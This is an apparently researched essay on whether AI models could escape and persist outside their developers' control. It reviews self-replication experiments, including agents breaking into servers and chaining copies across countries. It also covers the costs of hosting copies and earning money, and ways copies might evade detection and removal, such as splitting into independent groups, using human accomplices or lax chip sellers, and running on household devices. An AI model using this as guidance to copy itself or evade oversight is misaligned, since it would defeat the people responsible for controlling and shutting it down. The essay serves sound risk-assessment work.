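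The wider evidence from 2026 is mixed. Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical software flaws became public in October. He thought reports of overstretched security teams could mean the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs.

Even if open-weight models help careful organisations more than they help attackers, a rogue AI looking for somewhere to run could avoid those organisations and search for servers that have suitable chips but lack recent security updates.

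## Can models copy and restart themselves once the weights are in reach?

An AI that can read its own weights and access a server with suitable chips still has to move the file, install the inference software and the harness, and get the model to answer requests. Researchers have measured this skill by storing the weights on the agent's own machine, so that obtaining them takes almost no effort. In the invented numbers for Alder and Birch, this skill corresponds to the 0.8 chance of getting a copy running.

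### Agents with a login

Earlier tests mostly covered self-replication skills one at a time, as the AI Security Institute's RepliBench does, or required a model to install a small public model instead of itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues tested the whole process on 32 open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

Each agent ran in one container and had to start a working copy in another. Its prompt included an instruction to replicate itself and credentials for a service that would provide the second container. The agent then had to copy its weights and harness across, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. A tester sent the copy a greeting to check that it answered.

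Of the 32 models, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, and the much larger Mistral-Large both succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. These rates are rough because each model had only ten trials. Seven successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

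The agents didn't start with a detailed plan. In one successful run, which took 32 steps, Qwen2.5-72B first planned only to log in, start the container and replicate itself inside. At the fifteenth step, it still hadn't identified the file it needed to launch the model, referring to it only as "the correct script". It found the file after two more rounds of searching.

Models that scored higher on a general ability test also tended to replicate more often (a correlation of 0.69), and newer models did better than older ones of the same size. Llama 3.3 70B completed 32% more of the intermediate steps than Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released less than five months earlier.

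The agents had a lot of help, though. The folder they had to copy contained a script for launching that model, so they didn't have to work out the settings from scratch. But Pan and colleagues left some necessary packages off the list of required software, and the agents had to notice this and install them. Both containers were on the same physical server, so the weights never crossed the internet, and the second container already had a suitable chip. The researchers also tried targets with missing tools, a restricted network or too little disk space, and some runs still succeeded.

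These results are good evidence that models from 2024 could reinstall themselves when they had a working installation to copy and permission to use the new machine. Pan and colleagues left out closed models because a copy of the agent software would still depend on the provider's servers.

### Letting a cluster do the installing

Companies often run their services on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines and can start more copies of a service with one command. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) placed agents on a Kubernetes cluster and gave them ordinary operating tasks that never mentioned replication. They tested 21 model variants ten times in each of two situations.

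In one situation, heavy traffic slowed the agent's service, and adding copies was a normal way to fix it. Fourteen of the 21 variants launched at least one extra copy in 80% or more of their runs. Three smaller or older models never launched one.

In the other, harder situation, an automated process kept removing copies from the agent's deployment, the group of copies that Kubernetes manages together. Adding copies to that group helped only briefly, so the agent had to create a separate deployment. Fourteen variants never did this. Mistral Small launched extra copies in every run but always put them in the shrinking group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, creating a separate deployment in seven of ten runs.

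Many of the failures happened because the agents misread the situation. A Qwen3-8B agent scaled up an unrelated service because it picked the first name in an alphabetical list, and GPT-4o tried to scale up a deployment that didn't exist. An agent that makes such mistakes on a tidy cluster would probably struggle on someone else's unfamiliar server.

The successes are weak evidence of operating skill because Kubernetes does most of the installing. The agent only has to name an image, which is a ready-to-run software package. Zhang and colleagues explain that copies of open-weight models included the weights, while copies of closed models contained only the agent software, which called the original model over the network.

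Even some copies of open-weight models may have been incomplete. The load test first appeared in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Zhang and colleagues work. A later edition (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added the test with the shrinking deployment and included some of the agents' commands. In one run, a Qwen3-32B agent started its copies from an image with "api-mode" in its name, which suggests that the copies called a model running elsewhere.

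Liu and colleagues' replication table has the same 21 variants and results as Zhang and colleagues' table, although other parts of the Liu report list newer models such as GPT-5.2. The three publications therefore describe one set of experiments, on models from mid-2025 and earlier. The experiments also measured how often agents made more copies than the task needed, which mostly reflects propensity.

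### Adding a break-in

Neither group required the agent to break into the new machine. Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research added that step in May 2026.

The researchers set up two containers on a server with suitable chips. The agent worked in one, alongside the weights, the harness and the configuration files. The other ran a web application with a deliberate weakness that led to a login for the machine. The agent had to break in, gain full administrator control, copy the model across and start it. A run counted as a success if the model on the target answered requests. To see how far each run got, the researchers tracked eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying.

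Open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. The closed models' results measure how well they can install a model, but don't show that Claude or GPT could get its own weights running. Most successful agents copied the files straight from the first machine. Claude Opus 4.6 downloaded them from Hugging Face more often than any other model did.

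Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt, some of which called the task a security competition or a safety test. Models still refused in many runs, and the headline success rates exclude those runs.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, all runs | Success, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
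| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |

Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring skill, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. It also fits the case of a rogue AI, which would be unlikely to refuse its own plan. But refusals depended partly on the prompt's wording, so the remaining runs are not a random sample, and the success rates of models that often refused are less certain than they look.

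### Where the runs failed

All six closed models gained full control of the target in more than 90% of the runs they didn't refuse, but they differed greatly in what they did with that control.

| Model | Full control of target | Weights copied | Inference launched | Working copy | Success after full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 16% |
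| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 83% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 77 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 57% |

Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all got into the target almost every time, so nearly all of the improvement from 6% to 83% over nine months came from installing and starting the model. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 moved them in most runs, but only 6 of its 26 launches led to a model that answered. Opus 4.6 failed in only six runs after gaining control.

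The GPT models had the most trouble with launching inference. GPT-5 copied the weights 20 times but never started inference. GPT-5.4 started it in 12 of 29 cases, and every launch worked.

Opus 4 could easily take over a machine but had difficulty running a model on it. This difference depends on the targets, which were deliberately weak. Better-defended servers would be harder to break into, but installing a model on them would be no harder.

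Qwen3.5-122B scored low for a different reason. Copying a model takes many commands, which risked filling the open-weight models' context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Air and colleagues therefore split the work between two agents. The first broke in and then had to start the second, which began the copying with an empty context. In 15 of the 30 runs where Qwen3.5-122B gained full control, the second agent never started. In the other 15, it made a working copy nine times (60%).

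Qwen3.6-27B started the copying agent in 27 of 28 runs and got a working copy in 16 of those 27 (59%). So the two Qwen models did about equally well at the copying itself, and the larger one did worse overall mainly because it failed more often at the handover. The closed models worked as single agents, so they had no handover.

When an agent started copying itself but didn't finish, the usual causes were a full context or a file transfer that timed out. A better harness could prevent many of these failures without changing the model. Air and colleagues didn't tune the harness or the prompts for particular open-weight models, so their success rates probably understate what a determined person could achieve. An agent acting alone would have to use the harness it had or improve it without help.

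Air and colleagues point out that Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of the runs they didn't refuse. But Qwen3.6-27B had an easier job, because it was copying a smaller model that fits on one chip and could look at its own running installation. GPT-5.4 had to set up a larger model from stored files. The result shows that a small open-weight model can do the whole job, but not that it is as skilled as GPT-5.4.

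The 83% for Opus 4.6 is close to the 0.8 in the invented example, so 0.8 now looks reasonable for a strong model installing a medium-sized one. For Opus 4, the right figure would have been below 0.1.

### Three machines in a row

A copy is more worrying if it can make another copy. Air and colleagues tested whether it could by saving the machine from a successful run and starting an attack on a new target from there.

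Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy from such a machine in 10 of 114 runs. When the researchers repeated the process for a third target, the model succeeded in 6 of 94 runs, not counting 327 refusals. If the stages are independent, multiplying these rates by the 19% for the original target gives about a one-in-a-thousand chance that an unbroken chain reaches the third target.

The agents gained full control of the later targets more than 90% of the time, but they lost most of the runs at the handover or while copying or starting the model. Each copy had the same weights as the original, so it should have been just as capable. But an agent had set up the copy's machine, perhaps with files in unexpected places, which may have made the next installation harder.

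Qwen3.6-27B then completed a full chain of copies without saved machines. Air and colleagues rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the model one prompt on the Canadian server. It broke into the American server, installed itself and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the next copy to the Indian one. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, and no human stepped in. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still running.

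This shows that such a chain is possible on real servers in different countries, but Air and colleagues don't report how often one would succeed. If the model's 33% success rate held at every stage, about 4% of chains would reach the third copy. The researchers also made the chain easier by setting up the servers so that each machine could find its next target under the same name.

### Copying a file or training a replacement

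All the agents that moved a model in these experiments used an existing file. An AI that can't read its weights might instead try to train a replacement. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) examines how realistic this is.

Hintze first worked with tiny models of at most about 1.2 million weights. Each model produced a short program that built and trained the next model, which then produced the program again. Five of the nine leading models Hintze tried could write such a program, and so could two open-weight models with around 30 billion weights. Many current models can therefore write the code.

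But the tiny models could do nothing except reproduce. Hintze also had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest ordinary language models, train a new model on its output, which took billions of tokens and days of computing. The new model learned the replication program almost perfectly but only part of the original's knowledge. Hintze concludes that a large model can't yet reproduce this way, for technical and economic reasons.

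If Alder can't reach its own weights, then, training a replacement is a much worse option than downloading Birch's.

### The servers outside the laboratory

Air and colleagues deliberately made their targets easy, because they mainly wanted to study what happens after a break-in. Each application had one simple weakness, and there was no application firewall, intrusion-detection software or security staff. The machine's login was stored where an attacker who got into the application would see it, which the researchers say is rare in practice. The prompt gave the target's name, and every target had enough disk space and the right chips.

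Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* saw the experiment mainly as a sign of how AI hacking tools are developing, and less as a case of rogue AI escaping. That is fair, since the agents were following instructions. But a model that can install a copy on request also has the technical skill to do it without being asked.

The biggest gap is probably the search for a host, which Air and colleagues think is likely the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Only a small share of internet servers have suitable chips, and the researchers didn't test whether agents could find those servers.

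Finding suitable servers could matter more than installation skill. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one in 5,000 of the servers an agent can break into has suitable chips, and that the agent can't tell which until it is inside. With Opus 4.6's 83% success rate, it would need about 6,000 break-ins for each working copy. Perfect installation would reduce that to 5,000. Targeting likely places, such as university departments that do AI research, could reduce it to a few dozen.

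Suitable hosts are harder to find for the strongest models because those models are larger. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100 chips in these tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's compressed weights are about twelve times as large, and the model needs at least eight chips of a newer, scarcer type. None of these experiments tested whether an agent could install a model that big, which would have fewer possible hosts, take longer to transfer and be more complicated to set up.

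### Newer models and cheaper machines

The agents in Air and colleagues' experiment are several releases old. In October 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up by two of its researchers, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). They asked whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, which would avoid the need to find scarce chips.

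An agent that spreads this way has to cope with unfamiliar hardware. Installation instructions that work on an Nvidia server often fail on a Mac or a small hobbyist board, so the agent has to read the errors and work around them. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers had Qwen3.5-9B install another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of hardware, and it got the model running on eight. Pan and colleagues, using a single type of machine and a launch script, had succeeded only with models of at least 14 billion weights.

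The researchers also tested GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model, on a whole replication sequence. Its task was to spread a model with 8 billion weights across eight cloud machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other.

This rate is higher than any in Air and colleagues' experiment, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes. GLM-5.2 was also installing a far smaller model than itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. The small models would therefore probably be worse at spreading than the GLM-5.2 agent that installed them.

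The timing fits the usual lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so with a lag of three to seven months, an open-weight model of similar skill should have appeared between May and September. GLM-5.2 was in use by July. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's performance in these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

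Copies can also get better at installing themselves without any change to their weights. 华尔街见闻 reports that the share of successful installations rose from 45% to as much as 84% when agents passed their debugging notes to the next generation. In the earlier branching model, every copy had the same chance of leaving successors. With shared notes, that chance could rise as the copies spread, so a population that started below the threshold for growth might later cross it. Most tests start each agent without notes and would miss this effect.

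To see whether a larger model could run without data-centre chips, the Anthropic researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for $55 each. They divided a model with 26 billion weights among the boxes, so that each one did a small part of the calculation. The model ran, but the researchers set it up by hand, and it produced only 0.39 tokens per second.

At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes. An agent that needed 100,000 tokens to break into a new set of devices and install a copy would take about three days, compared with less than an hour for each copy in Air and colleagues' chain. Zhou and Freeman also expect a population of such copies to take days to double. An AI that can wait days for each copy may therefore be less limited by the shortage of servers with good chips than Air and colleagues thought, as long as its copies can stay on the devices for that long.

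## Could the copies pay for hardware and avoid being shut down?

Installing a copy can take less than an hour, but the copy needs hardware for as long as it runs. It can rent hardware, which takes a steady income, or take over other people's machines, which works only until somebody notices. In the invented numbers for Alder and Birch, the chance of keeping a copy running for a year was 0.3.

### The monthly bill

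Air and colleagues give rental prices for the hardware in their replication tests. One A100, enough for Qwen3.6-27B, costs $1 to $2 an hour. Two H100s, which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs, cost $5 to $8 an hour. Running the smaller model nonstop for a 30-day month (720 hours) therefore costs $720 to $1,440.

Kimi K3.1 Pro costs far more, because it needs at least sixteen B200s, which usually means two linked servers with eight chips each. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's price of $14.208 an hour for one B200.

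| Model | Hardware | Price per hour | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | $1–2 | $720–1,440 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | $5–8 | $3,600–5,760 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Sixteen B200s | About $227 | About $164,000 |

Other cloud companies may charge less than Amazon, but even with a 90% discount Kimi would cost about $16,000 a month. The best closed models probably cost more. Some may have over 5 trillion weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). If Goedecke's guess that Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty chips is right, running it at the B200 price would cost roughly $205,000 to $307,000 a month.

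These prices are for a whole installation, which can answer many requests at once. If Kimi's sixteen chips ran 100 agents, each agent would need to earn only about $1,640 a month. But the AI would then have to find work for 100 agents, as well as someone to rent it two scarce servers.

Servers running one model together don't need especially fast connections. If a large model passes 32 kilobytes from one server to the next for each token, a link that carries one gigabyte a second could handle about 30,000 tokens a second. Links that fast are ordinary inside a data centre. A rogue AI could therefore combine several common servers if it couldn't get the best ones, though a failure in any of them would stop the model.

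An agent can avoid renting chips by paying for a hosted model. *Personality self-replicators* gives the example of agents like OpenClaw, which can copy themselves by copying a few text files. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens the model writes, $2.50 per million new tokens it reads and stores for reuse, and $0.20 per million stored tokens it rereads. An agent that wrote 1 million tokens, read 4 million new ones and reread 50 million every day would pay $30 a day, or $900 a month.

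So for about the price of one A100, an agent could use a much stronger model than Qwen3.6-27B, as long as OpenAI didn't close its account.

### Completing a project and getting paid

The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

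Suppose a project pays $200 and a copy rents one A100 for $1,080 a month, the middle of the price range. The copy would need to complete five or six paid projects a month to cover its rent. At a success rate of 2.5%, it would have to attempt about 216 projects a month, which is impractical, but at 41.3% it would have to attempt only about 13.

This calculation is flawed because it combines the success rate of one of the best closed models with the hardware rent for a small open-weight one. Qwen3.6-27B would presumably succeed much less often. A model as good as Fable 5.2 would need hardware more like Kimi's, and at $200 a project it would have to attempt nearly 2,000 projects a month to cover the $164,000 rent. If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind closed ones, one could match Fable 5.2's score between February and June 2027, but it would probably also be large.

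The index also leaves out the hardest part of freelancing, which is finding clients and persuading them to hire a stranger. The agent starts with a project and a clear brief. A new freelance account has no reviews, and many freelance sites ask for an identity document and a bank account. Clients also ask for changes and sometimes refuse to pay. An agent that fails on 59% of its projects would soon have bad reviews, although it could improve its record by accepting only the kinds of work it does well.

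Rogue copies would also face competition. Anyone can pay Anthropic to use Fable 5.2 and offer the same services under their own name, and many clients could use the model themselves. As more people do this, the price of the work should fall towards the cost of running the model. A rogue copy would have to accept the same low prices while paying to stay hidden.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is good evidence that work quality is becoming less of an obstacle. But nobody has shown that an agent can support itself for months on honest work without a person lending it a name and a bank account.

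### Crime and stolen chips

Crime could earn a copy more than legitimate work. Renting one A100 for a year costs roughly $9,000 to $18,000, which a single successful fraud or ransom demand could cover. A copy that steals doesn't need good reviews from customers, but its victims complain to banks and the police. It also still has to use the money to get computing power.

A copy can avoid paying for hardware by breaking into a machine with suitable chips. In August 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) described a prototype worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow built it. The worm runs open-weight models on the machines it has infected and uses them to plan its next attacks, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The researchers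 released it on a test network with Windows, Linux and household devices, where it spread through weaknesses common in company networks.

Older worms such as WannaCry relied on particular flaws, and defenders could stop them by fixing those flaws. The prototype works out a separate attack for each machine, so no single fix would stop it.

The prototype is good evidence that a worm can run on stolen computing power for a while. It is much weaker evidence about how long the worm would last, because a test network has no owners who notice that their machines have become slow and call for help. Stealing computing power avoids the need to pay for it but makes detection a bigger problem, since an intruder loses a machine as soon as its owner finds out, while a paying customer can keep a server for years without attracting attention.

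### What models could do in tests

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) has the broadest public scores for these skills. It covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 task groups, including simplified versions of passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025.

The institute also published the top score at each stage for the third quarter of 2025:

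| Stage | Top score |
|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | 84% |
| Obtain weights | 80% |
| Keep access to the computers | 70% |
| Copy the model onto them | 46% |

The institute concluded that models were best at getting money and computing power but struggled at the later stages. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* listed access to new computers among the weak points, although that stage had the highest score. Models were clearly weakest at installing the copy. Their score for keeping access was only 14 points below their score for obtaining the computers.

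Installation has improved since then, as the 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 show. Neither result updates the 70% figure for keeping access, because the researchers measured whether a copy started, not how long it lasted.

That 70% is also an average over simplified tasks, not the chance that a real copy would survive for a month. The AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed at replication in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world.

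### Can sellers turn a rogue AI away?

People who doubt that rogue copies could last often point out that weights do nothing without hardware to run them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write in *How to Count AIs*, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." Companies own most of the best chips, and the doubters think these companies could refuse to serve rogue AIs. They accept that it is hard to stop an AI from making money through crime, but expect it to be easier to stop the AI from spending that money on chips. They also argue that larger operations are easier to find, so a rogue AI would have to stay small to avoid getting caught.

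The law requires banks to check who their customers are, which makes it harder to launder money. Governments could require the same of companies that rent out chips. Arbel and colleagues propose a stricter system for AI agents in general. An agent would act through a special kind of corporation, owned by identifiable people, and would need that corporation's digital certificate to make contracts or spend its money. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so the law would have to require agents to use the system. A cloud company could then refuse any agent without a certificate.

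Others think such controls would leave too many gaps. A participant in an online debate about this reported renting three servers, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. A rogue AI could also pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, receive deliveries through intermediaries, or hire someone to set up an apparently normal AI startup. The startup's founder would be a real person, so the cloud company could check their passport without discovering that an AI was giving the orders.

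One reported rental is weak evidence about the whole market, but a few careless sellers could defeat a policy of refusing rogue AIs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 companies rent out single A100s and 95% of them reliably refuse rogue customers. A copy of a small model could still rent from the other ten. If only 20 companies can supply sixteen linked B200s, the same refusal rate leaves one, which police or intelligence agencies could watch closely. Identity checks should therefore work better against large models than small ones.

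Small models can also run on hardware that doesn't have to be rented. Air and colleagues point out that both of their single-chip Qwen3.6 models fit on the best consumer graphics cards. Governments would find it very hard to track every gaming computer, and if an AI bought one, no rental company could cut it off.

The doubters are right that a rogue AI needs chips and that sellers could do more to control access to them. There is little evidence that sellers currently do enough to stop someone from renting a single chip. A customer who wants sixteen of the newest chips for months has far fewer sellers to choose from, and those sellers have more reason to ask questions.

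### Finding and removing the copies

An outside copy can keep running until somebody notices it, recognises what it is, finds the machine's owner and gets the owner to shut it down.

According to Air and colleagues, signs of a new copy include large file transfers, unusual use of the chips, newly started inference software and scans of the network for other machines. But companies that work with AI move large models and start inference software every day. The agents in the experiments also transferred the files in at least four ways and set up their machines differently, so a rule that detected one copy might miss the next.

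Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the 10 days that the security company Mandiant found companies typically take to detect an intruder. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because a copy could only keep making another every hour if it found suitable machines that quickly. Mandiant's figure also comes from a 2024 report on attacks mostly by people, and it is a median, so defenders find half of the intruders sooner.

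Borders slow a shutdown because police in one country can't simply seize a server in another, and a request for help can take much longer than an hour. In the chain of copies that ran from Canada to India, crossing a border was as easy for the agent as moving between machines in one region. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's warning that anyone trying to shut down such an agent would face a "jurisdictional nightmare".

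A rogue AI could make removal harder by dividing itself into groups that don't share accounts, suppliers or methods. Suppose there are 100 such groups and an international effort has a 95% chance of finding each one. On average, five would remain, and if the searches were independent, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.6%. People who make this argument often compare the groups to insurgents or criminal hackers, whom governments rarely eliminate completely. Most don't claim that the remaining copies could take over the world, or even get a large share of its chips.

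The comparison with human groups has limits, because copies of one model share weaknesses that members of a hacker network don't. Groups of copies would also need to avoid contact to stay independent, which would make it harder to share money or warn each other.

### Cheap devices are hard to police but unreliable

Copies could be hardest to remove from household devices. Few owners of a TV box check what is running on it, and Zhou and Freeman note that copies on such devices would have no central point to shut off.

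But a model split across fifteen TV boxes, as in Anthropic's demonstration, breaks easily, because losing one box stops it unless another can take over its part. If each box has a 99% chance per day of staying available, all fifteen stay available for ten days only 22% of the time:

0.99^(15 × 10) ≈ 0.22

A copy would therefore run very slowly, and it would need spare boxes and have to keep replacing lost ones. Owners unplugging their televisions might limit such a copy more than a security team would.

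Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the wider conclusions of Anthropic's study. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines didn't require a password. The instruction to spread matters only for whether a model would start on its own. The other two objections are good reasons to doubt that GLM-5.2 could spread as reliably on real networks, but they are less relevant to whether people could remove the copies, which the study didn't test.

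### Can copies multiply faster than people remove them?

In the earlier branching model, a population of copies could last only if each copy had more than a 0.5 chance of leaving two successors before it disappeared. Detection times and copying speeds can be turned into that number. If each copy makes *b* new copies a day on average and has a constant daily rate of removal *d*, the chance that it reproduces before its removal is

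a = b / (b + d)

This is above 0.5 whenever *b* is larger than *d*. If half of all copies last at least 10 days, *d* is about 0.069 a day and the average copy lasts 14.4 days. Each copy then has to make more than one new copy every 14.4 days for the population to grow.

| One new copy every | Half of copies last | Chance of reproducing first | Lineages that persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 days | 0.83 | 79% |
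| 3 days | 1 day | 0.32 | None |
| 30 days | 10 days | 0.32 | None |
| 30 days | 60 days | 0.74 | 65% |

The three-day rows roughly match the speed Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices. At that speed, copies would spread if defenders took as long as Mandiant's 10 days, but would die out if defenders took only one day. The last row shows that copies can also spread slowly if people take even longer to remove them.

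For copies that pay rent, income limits how fast they can multiply. Suppose a new copy needs a month's rent, $1,080, before it starts earning. If copies last 14.4 days on average, each would have to earn about $3,330 a month, three times its rent, to cover its own rent and fund one replacement, which would keep the population steady. At $200 a project and a 41.3% success rate, that means attempting about 40 projects a month. If copies lasted a year on average, each would need to earn only about $1,170 a month.

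A copy that pays its bills and avoids attention could well last a year, since nobody would have a reason to complain about it. One that relies on fraud or stolen machines has lower costs but will probably lose its hardware sooner. The best strategy for a small model may be to do ordinary paid work through a human accomplice, who would supply the identity and bank account and might not know they were working with an AI.

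Nobody has real figures for *b* or *d*. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) said in October that a full escape was still hypothetical. The best figures for removal therefore come from cases involving human intruders, and the best figures for copying come from tests without defenders. The price figures are much more reliable. They suggest that hardware rent alone wouldn't stop a small model, while a model of Kimi's size would need an income of millions of dollars a year or a way to run undetected in somebody else's data centre.

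## How much do autonomy evaluations tell us?

Most of the evidence on whether an AI can operate model weights comes from autonomy evaluations, which test whether it can carry out long tasks alone, such as getting computers, earning money or copying itself. These tests usually give the AI model weights or let it download them. A good score suggests that the AI could run a copy if it had the weights, but not that it could get them.

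### What a pass means

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model reaches this threshold if it can pay for computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan fails. METR's researchers deliberately didn't require the model to be able to take its weights or escape its developer, because they wanted the threshold to be useful even after a leak or a theft, when the AI might already have its weights and the thieves could train it to be more dangerous.

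OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic then developed their own versions. Pan and colleagues compare the tasks, and none of those that involve running a model requires the agent to take its own weights from a guarded server.

| Developer of the test | Task | Where the model comes from |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Set up GPT-J on a rented server | Public download |
| OpenAI | Run Mistral 7B in a container | Public download |
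| Google DeepMind | Install Mistral 7B on a cloud machine and ask it a question | Public download |
| Anthropic | Write a worm that steals access keys and calls a hosted model | The developer's servers, where the weights stay |

Mistral 7B has about 7 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 400 times as many. An agent that can install Mistral 7B on one chip may not be able to run a leading model across sixteen chips.

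OpenAI's original 2023 policy did mention weight theft. According to Pan and colleagues, a model reached the highest risk level for autonomy if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, take its own weights despite current security, or do AI research fully autonomously. A closed model needs both of the first two abilities to run a copy of itself outside its developer's systems, unless somebody else steals the weights. The policy was more cautious than that, because either ability alone was enough for the highest risk level.

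METR chose tasks that it thought were easier than real replication, so failing most of them was good evidence that an agent couldn't replicate. Agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model completed only the easiest tasks. One agent, told to obtain a student's password with a fake email, researched a different person with the same name. Passing all twelve tasks would have been much weaker evidence that an agent could replicate, because real replication is harder.

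Scoring rules also affect what a pass means. In an early Anthropic autonomy test, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes, a model had to pass at least half of five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with only a 7% chance per attempt would pass such a task about half the time:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

This rule makes sense for an AI that can try again without anyone noticing, but it is much too generous for steps where a single failure would alert the security team.

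Automatic scoring can miss shortcuts too. When OpenAI tested its o1 model, researchers read the runs that had passed and found major parts of each task incomplete. In several runs, the agent had used an easier model instead of Mistral 7B.

### How replication dropped out of company policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made early signs of autonomous replication a trigger for its ASL-3 safeguards, which include stronger protection for the weights. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the trigger to a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but wouldn't automatically have to apply them.

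Anthropic said the old trigger had been an attempt to set some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't require ASL-3. At the same time, it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

A comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the new policy "almost maximally flexible" and complained that Anthropic hadn't explained the weaker treatment of replication. Anthropic did give a reason, essentially that it now thought the risk was lower, but didn't include the analysis behind that conclusion.

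Another objection, raised in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, is that the 2024 policy covered only security and left out self-exfiltration, in which a model takes its own weights. The 2023 policy had aimed at "containment", which was supposed to cover both self-exfiltration and theft by people. Anthropic has since closed part of this gap by treating its own models as possible insiders in its plan for monitoring AI development.

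In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again and dropped replication from the thresholds entirely. A later version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers automated research, and the fourth covers misaligned AI systems that people rely on heavily in high-stakes settings and that could commit serious sabotage.

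The reasons for the February rewrite weren't specific to replication. In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available before laboratory studies finished.

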